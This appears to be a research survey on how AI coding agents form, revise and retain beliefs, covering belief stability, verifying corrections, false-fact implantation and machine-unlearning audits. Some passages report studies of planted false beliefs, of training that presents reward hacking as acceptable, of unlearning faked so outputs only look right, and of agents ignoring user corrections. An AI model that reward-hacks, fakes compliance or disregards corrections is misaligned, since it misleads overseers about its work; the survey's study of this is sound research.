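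Grok 4's changes after reading are harder to dismiss as an effect of resampling. On the scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved an average of 45 to 56 points away from its initial stance after four of the seven conservative texts, and hardly more than one point after any of the seven progressive ones. Most of its initial answers were progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction, but resampling would have moved the answers by about the same amount after every text.

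A better design is to ask the model again without giving it anything new. Hao, Wu and colleagues did this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), using five copies of GPT-4o that answered multiple-choice exam questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37.0% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered on its own, and 46.9% changed when it saw the others' answers. The second figure alone would therefore greatly overstate the other copies' influence. The wording of the request also mattered. On a harder set of questions, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again, compared with 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider.

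The developer can use this control by running the coding agent several times in the old context before concluding that a new context changed its assumption. Variation between those runs may also suggest that the assumption is more likely to change in a new context, because *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts that varied on resampling were also the most likely to flip when someone altered the scenario.

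### Newer models and factual questions

The closest thing to a replication on newer models suggests the opposite. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 questions from international opinion surveys. The models included three from the GPT-5.6 family. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones. This isn't enough to conclude that newer models are steadier, because these debates put less pressure on them. The models did not have to start from opposing views, and each could see its own initial answer throughout.

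Qian also told the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The models reported strong agreement with the other side in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones, but their chosen answers seldom changed. An agent that writes "good point, I agree" may only be following the tone of the conversation.

For factual beliefs, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested twelve open-weight models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A probe estimated how strongly a model supported a statement P, and then how strongly it supported "Given x, P" for many other statements x that the model did not reject. The stability of P is

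the number of statements x that leave support for P above a threshold ÷ the number of statements x tested

In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. So on average, a belief about a medicine fell below the threshold when combined with 29% of the other statements, most of them presumably irrelevant to it. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because a second method of estimating stability gave values close to 1. The ranking of beliefs from fragile to stable was more consistent across methods.

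Dies and colleagues then took pairs of beliefs that the probe had scored as equally strong and challenged the models on them three times in conversation. The less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, and only 11 of the 30 were clearly different from zero. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

A model learns where cities are during training, and a good model should keep those beliefs in any conversation. But an agent can learn which version a particular server is running only from its context, and its assumption should change if it opens a newer deployment file. The developer needs to know whether the assumption changes for that kind of reason.

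### Three ways to understand the changes

One reading is that the agent has a single belief state that responds to evidence. Whatever it reads may change its mind, but only by bearing on the question, and the new belief should then show up in everything the agent does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best support for this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a kidney test, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social-science experiment came out. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts that asked for a probability, a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

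log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β depend on the prompt and z on the case. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. A second hidden number brought no detectable improvement, so the answers looked like expressions of one belief and not of two.

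But the 16 prompts varied the question and left the evidence alone. Every prompt about a patient came with the same medical record, so the experiment couldn't show whether a belief survives a change of surroundings. Geng and colleagues' results are awkward for this reading. They removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question and gave Grok 4 what was left of the conservative texts. It still changed between 83.3% and 90.0% of its answers on a selected set of questions, compared with 90.0% after the full texts. If evidence about gun control had changed its view on gun control, removing that evidence should have made a difference. (A similarity score chose the sentences, and it may have missed arguments that bear on the question indirectly.)

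Philosophers developed a second reading to explain people's beliefs. In 1982, David Lewis described having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis's explanation was that they belonged to separate fragments, each of which guided his actions in some situations, and that he hadn't noticed the conflict because no situation required all three at once. A fragmented coding agent would always assume 3.9 when it worked on deployment and 3.12 when it chose libraries.

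On the third reading, the agent has no belief beyond the role it is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, then replayed scripted conversations to the model. After a conversation in which an assistant came to make mystical claims about chakras, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

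In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's reading switched back and forth as Gemma took each part in turn, too quickly and regularly to be a response to evidence. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect than a conversation in which the model had apparently taken part. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs.

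Fragmentation could explain some of this as well, since a role may be one of the cues that bring up a fragment. The steady answers to general questions don't settle the matter, because both sides of an argument about consciousness would agree that sound can't travel through a vacuum. The readings do make different predictions about the coding agent:

| | One belief state | Several partial belief states | Only a role |
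|---|---|---|---|
| What changes the assumed version | Evidence about the server | A change of task or files that brings up another fragment | A change in the part the agent is playing |
| The agent returns to an earlier task after seeing better evidence | It keeps the new assumption | It goes back to the old one | It keeps whichever suits the part |
| The prompt says "you are a cautious reviewer", and the files stay the same | No change | Possible change | Probable change |

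The last test is easy to run because the developer only has to edit one line of the prompt. If the assumed version changes with the job title, evidence about the server can't explain the change.

An agent's answer may also differ from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent's own reasoning is part of its context, so two runs that start from the same prompt can soon hold different beliefs.

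### Whether a language model ought to be consistent

The coding agent might assume 3.9 for one purpose and 3.12 for another. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether language models can be called irrational for such inconsistency. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate norms of consistency that apply to people, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it.

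According to Hofweber and colleagues, the norms apply only to something that has beliefs, and a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is fine even though you aren't, but believing it is a mistake. A language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs in this sense. It may contain a representation of the world, even an accurate one, but the representation only has to help predict text, and a simpler, less accurate one might help more.

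Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of consistency apply to some language models and not to others. The models behind coding agents have had much further training, so the norms plausibly apply to them. One might object that raters can reward only what seems true to them, and that they also reward helpfulness and brevity.

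Even if the norms apply, it isn't obvious whose beliefs have to be consistent. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is the model in a particular context. If the believer is the model, an agent that assumes 3.9 in one run and 3.12 in another contradicts itself. If the believer is the instance, the two runs have different believers, more like two colleagues who have read different reports. Within a single setting, Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21% of the probability estimates they checked in pairs were exactly consistent, but typical departures were only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

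The developer has a practical reason to care whichever view is right, because code written for 3.9 and a library that needs 3.10 will end up on the same server.

### A model for each context

To allow for changes, let C be a set of contexts and let A_c be the agent's model in context c. The original problem is the special case in which A_c is the same for every c. Suppose the agent chooses the same plan π in all of these contexts. A set of edits E to the user's model U then explains the plan throughout if

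cost(π, U + E) = best(U + E), and every edit in E agrees with A_c for every c in C

In a hypothetical example, the coding agent writes the long chain of tests in three contexts. The developer thinks a match statement would be better, but any one of three facts would rule it out. The table shows which of these facts the agent's model contains in each context.

| What the agent has in its context | Production runs 3.9 | The style guide bans match statements | The code formatter can't read match statements |
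|---|---|---|---|
| The old deployment file and the formatter's settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| The style guide and the formatter's settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| The formatter's settings only | No | No | Yes |

In the first context, "production runs 3.9" meets the original definition of an explanation. The formatter explanation is equally short, and the original algorithm might return either, but only the formatter explanation works in all three contexts. A developer who was given the version explanation would expect a match statement once the agent believed production ran 3.12, which would be wrong in the second and third contexts.

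Now suppose the formatter can read match statements after all, and the agent knows this. The agent still writes the chain of tests in the first two contexts, but for different reasons, and in the third it writes a match statement. No single set of edits can explain all this, because the same edited model would have to make the chain of tests best in two contexts and the match statement best in another. The developer needs a conditional explanation, such as "when the old deployment file is in its context, the agent assumes 3.9". The user's model then has to vary with the context too, and the requirement becomes

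cost(π_c, U_c + E_c) = best(U_c + E_c) for every c in C

where every edit in E_c agrees with A_c. An explanation of this kind is no longer just a list of facts about the task. It also has to convey when the agent relies on each of them.

Earlier work applied this idea to the user's model. Sreedharan and colleagues look for one explanation that works in every possible user model, which they call a conformant explanation. Explanations worked out separately for each possible user might not fit together. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) likewise attaches probabilities to the user's beliefs and treats the agent's knowledge as fixed and correct. Applying the idea to the agent's model extends this work but loses an important guarantee. A robot unsure of the user's model can always fall back on telling the user everything, but no explanation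 to the developer can make the coding agent's models match one another.

A weaker goal may be more realistic. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the user models in which it works. One could similarly weight the agent's contexts by how often they occur. If the old deployment file is in the agent's context for 60% of its work on the service, "it assumes 3.9" has a robustness of 60%. The developer could accept that or ask for the condition as well.

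The developer also has to choose which contexts an explanation must cover. Every added message creates a new context, and the more contexts the explanation must cover, the fewer facts will qualify. If an assumption had an independent 90% chance of being present in each context, it would be present in all of three contexts 73% of the time, but in all of twenty only 12% of the time. The developer would do better to pick a few contexts that matter, such as the kinds of task the agent will do on this service next month. Even the small case above, with three facts and three contexts, requires 90 measurements if each fact is checked ten times in each context to allow for chance.

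## Whether an update to the agent's beliefs can be verified

Suppose the developer has found that the coding agent assumes production runs Python 3.9. Someone has upgraded the server, so the developer tells the agent, "Production runs 3.12 now." The agent replies, "Understood, 3.12." The developer wants to know whether anything has changed besides the two messages added to the conversation.

With a planning file, the developer could find out by reading the changed line and running the planner again. A language-model agent may still hold the old version in its weights, its notes or its code. "The agent now believes 3.12" could therefore mean any of five things, each stronger than the one before:

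| Claim | What the developer would see | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acknowledges the correction | "Understood, 3.12" | The reply may be a formality |
| It restates the correction | It answers "3.12" when asked for the version | It may be copying the answer from the chat |
| It acts on the correction now | It uses a match statement in the handler when asked for one | It may have changed only that piece of code |
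| It draws the consequences elsewhere | It accepts a library that needs Python 3.10 and runs its tests under 3.12 | It may go back to 3.9 in a new session |
| It keeps the correction later and under challenge | It still writes for 3.12 next week, and doesn't give in when a colleague asks, "Are you sure?" | It may fail in a situation that nobody tried |

Python 3.12 doesn't require match statements, so if the agent writes another chain of if-else tests, the developer learns little about whether it acts on the correction. To find out, the developer has to set a task where the version makes a difference.

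### Agreeing without revising

An agent's acknowledgement of a clarification is weak evidence of revision. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models short dialogues that began with an ambiguous request, which the user later clarified. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time and revised their work 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised their work 94.3% of the time, so a model can also revise without acknowledging the clarification.

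A revised answer may still keep traces of the abandoned interpretation. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an assistant assumes a memo is for a board meeting, and the user then explains that it is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone. Lin and colleagues found more of these traces in code than in prose. They suggest that an early assumption about a program spreads into its interfaces, data structures and control flow, where a local edit can't remove it.

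When the model was told to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and the measured traces disappeared. The experiment was small, and one of the two Gemini models did the grading, but the instruction is easy to try. The developer could write "production runs 3.12, so redo anything that depended on 3.9" instead of only stating the version. Making the model keep an explicit record of the current state of the task was less helpful. The score for leftover traces rose from 0.177 with the plain conversation to 0.295 with the record, perhaps because the model recorded guesses as settled facts.

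Agents working on real codebases also tend to make local repairs. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false claims in coding agents' reasoning and the effects of correcting them. In 47 runs with several important false claims, correcting a single claim led the agent to fix the linked defect in 91 of 102 cases, but to complete the task in only 9. The agents' original patches changed a median of 101 lines, and the corrected versions differed from them by a median of 13 lines.

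The low completion rate is partly to be expected because the other false claims were still there. But even in runs with only one important false claim, the agent completed the task after a correction in only 12 of 80 cases. Sometimes the agent reasoned correctly but failed to carry out its conclusion. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, deleted it from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file.

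Restating a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will reason from it either. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how language models handle exceptions to general rules. Several models correctly classified a new fact as weakening a conclusion, but answered in the same turn that the conclusion still followed. The coding agent could likewise agree that the upgrade removes the reason to avoid match statements, and then say they are unavailable.

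### How deeply a model takes in a fact

The most thorough tests of whether a model applies a new fact elsewhere and keeps it under challenge come from research on implanting false facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news that postdated the model's training data (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to obvious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Each came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

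They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Direct editing. An algorithm changed the weights that link a subject to an object, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
- Synthetic documents. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

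To test generality, they set tasks in which the fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. They then used probes to test whether the model represented the fact the same way it represents true statements.

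Direct editing did badly on all three tests. Training on synthetic documents did well, except with the most implausible facts. One model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

The results for prompting matter most here, because a user's correction is also text in the prompt. Prompted models used the implanted facts in related tasks about as readily as models trained on documents, but often abandoned them when challenged, so they met only part of the standard set by the five claims. If a developer sees the agent accept the new library and run its tests under 3.12, that is good evidence that the agent is applying the correction to related tasks, but it doesn't show much about whether the correction will last.

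Looking at activations might not have revealed the weakness. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most prompted facts as true, even though the models gave them up easily. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, using implanted facts known to be true or false. These picked out most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones implanted with documents. But building such a probe requires already knowing which implanted facts are false. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a difference in representation doesn't prove disbelief, since it may only reflect how the fact was implanted.

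They also told a model to pretend that a fact was true. It did well on direct questions about the fact but badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. An agent could therefore answer "3.12" to a direct question without relying on the version at all.

### Whether depth is the right standard

Training can make a model treat text in its prompt more like its own knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then tested the model with new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on ten thousand facts. The trained model kept to these facts better than a model without this training, but it gave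 way to push-back more often than a model trained on documents about the specific fact being tested.

The measure counts an answer as a failure if the model names the prompt as its source, because it is meant to help build safety tests in which a model takes a false situation to be real. A developer would usually want the model to name its source. "You told me on Monday that production runs 3.12" is a better answer than "3.12" because a colleague who doubts it knows who to ask.

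A model can pass the tests of depth and still not behave as if it held the belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that early attempts at training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that showed up reliably in direct answers but often not in tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a gap between stated belief and behavior that is harder to detect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view in direct answers, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

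Jose and Stastny next trained the model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave elsewhere, but telling them in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable prevents this. The documents should have had the same effect if the model had really taken in their message. Instead, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

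This belief was an attitude rather than a plain fact, and it had to displace the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. When the documents linked cheating to a new ethical stance instead, the later training had the expected effect. A belief about which version of Python a particular server runs is more like the new stance, because the model has no earlier knowledge of that server to displace. Still, the belief in the experiment passed a broad set of tests and then failed in a situation outside them.

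### When the agent should give way

All the facts in Slocum and colleagues' robustness tests were false, so a model that abandoned one when challenged became more accurate. But a user's correction may be true or false. If the developer was thinking of the test machine and production still runs version 3.9, the agent should drop the correction if it later logs in to the server and reads the version. A test that counted this as a failure would give higher scores to agents that ignore evidence.

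How far the agent should move depends on how reliable the developer is. Suppose that only 3.9 and 3.12 are possible, the agent's confidence in 3.9 is p, and the developer is right about such things with probability r. After the developer says "3.12", Bayes' rule gives

P(3.9) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If the agent was 80% confident, the results are as follows:

| How often the developer is right | Confidence the agent should still have in 3.9 |
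|---|---|
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 4% |

With a developer who is right 70% of the time, the agent should still think 3.9 more likely, and the sensible response is to check the server before writing anything. (If the developer says "write this for 3.12", that is a decision about the code, and the agent has no probability to weigh.)

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of calculation to judge how language models respond to advice. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read that another model, with a stated accuracy such as 70%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. Opposing advice changed its confidence far more than Bayes' rule allows, and agreement had no comparable effect. So an agent that switches to 3.12 at once may be reacting more to the contradiction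 than to the developer's knowledge of the server.

Surprise can distort an update too. Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a message on an agent's beliefs depends only on its relative likelihood under each possibility. Halving a message's likelihood under both 3.9 and 3.12 makes it more surprising but no more informative. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives formal conditions under which an agent departs from this rule and moves further from its earlier belief just because the message was rare.

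The developer can therefore learn more from two kinds of challenge than from one. The agent should keep the correction if a colleague only asks "Are you sure?", because the question contains almost no evidence. If a new log from the production server shows 3.9, that is evidence, so the agent should reconsider or at least report the conflict.

### Why agents show both inertia and over-reaction

Some agents barely change their beliefs when their observations contradict them, a failure that Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call "belief inertia" in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They studied agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. In one example, an agent sees a knife on the table, reasons that it still needs to find one, and searches elsewhere.

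To measure it, they stopped the agent at several points and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box. Let ℓ be the score that the model gives to a possible answer before choosing one. The strength of the belief is

[ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] with the agent's history − [ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)] without it

The subtraction removes any tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of what has happened. In 100 cases where the agent ignored an observation, it started with no strong belief about the fact in question. After acting but before seeing the result, it formed a strong, wrong expectation, which the observation then weakened only slightly.

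Wang and colleagues selected these cases because the agents had failed in this way, so the cases can't show how often a typical observation has so little effect. When the researchers added a plain description of the true situation to the context, the agents answered correctly and completed many more of the tasks. The developer's message about the server resembles this description, while a version number in a log resembles the observation that the agents ignored. An agent could therefore accept the correction from the developer after overlooking the same fact in its own tool output.

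Other agents change their beliefs too much. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. After each batch of results, a language model estimated from the five models' reasoning how likely they considered each option to be part of the best solution.

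The researchers relied on a property of rational beliefs known as the martingale property. A rational agent can't predict which way its next piece of evidence will move it, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. One can test for this by fitting a line to many updates:

new belief − old belief = a + M × old belief

For an ideal reasoner, M is zero. M is positive when beliefs that start high tend to rise further, and negative when they tend to fall back. M was negative at every step of the search, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals, so the models were over-reacting to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

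This measure needs to be adjusted for noise. If a measurement of the old belief is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and even an ideal reasoner will seem to over-react. Akke and colleagues made this adjustment. A developer who compares the agent's answers before and after a correction has the same problem, and needs several answers from before the correction and several from after.

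Inertia and over-reaction can both be real, partly because researchers have measured them in different situations. *Martingale Score* (2025) introduced the test for language models, and Akke and colleagues report that it found entrenchment when models reasoned repeatedly, without new data, about subjects they already knew well. Earlier studies had found over-reaction mostly in abstract card games, where models had no useful knowledge and the evidence was weak. In the biochemical searches, models had both knowledge and new data, and the data influenced them more. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested updated too little in response to evidence, though larger ones came closer to Bayes' rule.

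The other reason is that models may rely too heavily on whatever is in the context, which can make them change their answers too rarely or too readily. Kumaran and colleagues found that a small Gemma model changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer, and in 32.5% when they hid it. The model also lost too much confidence when outside input contradicted it. Akke and colleagues found that models kept proposing experiments close to those already listed in the context, and explored more widely once the researchers removed the list and left them only a statistical tool. It is a reasonable guess that the same mechanism explains the household agents' wrong expectations, because the agents formed these expectations just after taking an action.

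If this is right, the developer should look for different errors in the old session and in a new one. In the old session, where the agent's own chain of tests is still in context, the likely error is that the agent keeps writing for 3.9. In a new session that opens with "production runs 3.12", the agent may also use newer syntax in a script for another server that runs 3.9. A test that only checks whether the agent changed its behavior too little will miss this second error.

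### Corrections that have to last

A correction made in the chat lasts only while it is in the context. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers criticised the harmful answers of four chatbots, which acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism in all 6,377 cases. The researchers then resent the original prompts in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, and the chatbots again answered at least 99% of them instead of refusing. This was expected, since nothing carried the criticism over to the new sessions, but the chatbots had not indicated that their agreement would last only until the end of the conversation.

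Agents with a memory can carry a correction over to later tasks but may still fail to apply it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that users had given to real coding agents, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. They turned some of these corrections into 19 new tasks with 29 checks and measured how often six models complied.

| What the agent had available | Checks passed |
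|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by a standard memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Some agents that failed had acknowledged the correction, retrieved it from memory or repeated it in their plan. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. That may be defensible when the correction is a rule about tidiness, but not when it is about which version of Python a server runs.

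### How many tests are enough

Suppose the developer tries the agent on k tasks where the version matters, in new sessions, and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^k. The failure rates that would make the result less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

After 60 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. Over 200 tasks, a 5% rate would mean about ten failures. One failure among the 60 tests would raise the 5% limit to about 8%.

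The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If the developer runs ten tasks six times each, and runs of the same task tend to have the same result, the 60 passes provide little more evidence than ten independent passes, for which the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. Test results from three hundred handlers for one web service are no evidence about how the agent will handle database migrations, or about what it will do after the company behind it replaces the underlying model. Jose and Stastny's model would have passed any number of further questions about reward hacking, because its failure was in how it responded to later training.

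Tests also lose some of their value once someone trains a model to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger tried rewarding their model for using the facts in the tag without mentioning the tag, which is almost exactly what their main measure counts. The model's scores improved, but they warn that this training makes the scores harder to trust. As a separate check, they used a tool that translates activations into words and found little sign that the model represented the facts as false.

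Small differences in behaviour take many tests to detect. According to *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026), telling two models apart with a given reliability requires the number of queries multiplied by the average divergence between their answers to exceed a fixed amount. A difference one tenth as large therefore needs at least ten times as many queries. The developer has to tell the corrected agent apart from one that never saw the old deployment file. If they differ only in an occasional choice of library, a short series of tests will probably not show it.

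### What the final model can prove

A company might train a correction into the model's weights instead of relying on the context. Researchers have studied how to verify such changes mainly for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model, usually because someone has a legal right to have their data deleted.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can prove from the finished model that it has unlearned deleted data. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A company that kept a log of its training could replace every batch containing the deleted data with another that gives almost the same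 step. The log would then appear to prove that the model had never used the data, although the company hadn't changed the model. Thudi and colleagues carried out such substitutions on standard models and datasets.

They conclude that a company can at most prove that it followed a suitable procedure. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) designed a way to do this in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*. The company supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the unlearning procedure and that the data is not in the new training set. The researchers implemented this method for linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

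The impossibility result is about a model's history, but the developer mostly cares about what the agent will do next. An old deployment file that the agent once read doesn't matter if it no longer affects the agent's code. So the result doesn't rule out verifying that an agent now works from 3.12. It is a reason to check the update procedure as well as the outcome, which is much easier for a context than for weights. The developer can start a new session that includes the correction and leaves out the old file, the notes based on it and the code written for 3.9, and can read the context to confirm this. The equivalent for weights is retraining the model from scratch, which is usually far too expensive. Even with a clean context, the weights can still affect the code, for example through a habit of avoiding recent features.

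A model's outputs alone are weaker evidence of an internal change than its internals are. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning verification, separates checks on a model's behaviour from checks on its parameters. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that a provider can make a model's outputs look right without removing what it learned, and that comparing its internal representations before and after the change is much better at exposing this.

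*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) evaluates eleven unlearning methods on how well they forget, how well they preserve other abilities, whether they reveal what someone deleted, and whether the provider can offer evidence of the deletion. None does well on all four. The paper's own method adjusts the unlearned model, where necessary, to increase the statistic that an auditor would measure. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts whose content is much less likely under the unlearned model. The scores improve considerably, but the model that writes the drafts still contains the data.

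If a filter rejected all code written for Python 3.9, the agent would pass every test for Python 3.12 while its language model kept proposing the old style. The developer might not object, since the code would be usable whether or not the model had changed. Someone who wanted their data deleted would have reason to object if a filter only hid it.

### Checking one task at a time

The developer can probably avoid most of the difficulties above, because they seldom need to know what the agent believes in general. To check one handler, it is enough to run the code under Python 3.12, search it for a match statement and read what changed. The bound of 3/k is for predicting future work from a sample, so it isn't needed to check finished work.

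The figures from *TellOnce* support the reply. Selecting the relevant rules for the agent was no better than giving it all of them, and the clearest improvement came when software also checked the work against the rules. Even with these checks, 29.9% of the requirements were unmet. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated users' preferences in every applicable case without a memory and in 39.2% of cases with the full system.

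A check on finished work is also only as reliable as the tests. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, some runs passed all their tests after only one of the agent's false claims was corrected. The tests presumably missed the defects that the other claims caused. Some actions, such as deleting a database, leave nothing to check afterwards, so any check has to happen before the action.

The reply is strongest when someone reviews every result, and weakens as the agent works more on its own. A developer who needs one script this afternoon can stop testing once the agent has acted on the correction. A developer who will assign the agent work on the same service for a month has reason to test related tasks in new sessions, with and without the old files. If the agent will deploy code overnight that nobody reviews, sixty passes are still consistent with one bad deployment in twenty. The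 developer may do better to have the deployment system look up the server's version and run the tests under it, whichever version the agent assumes.
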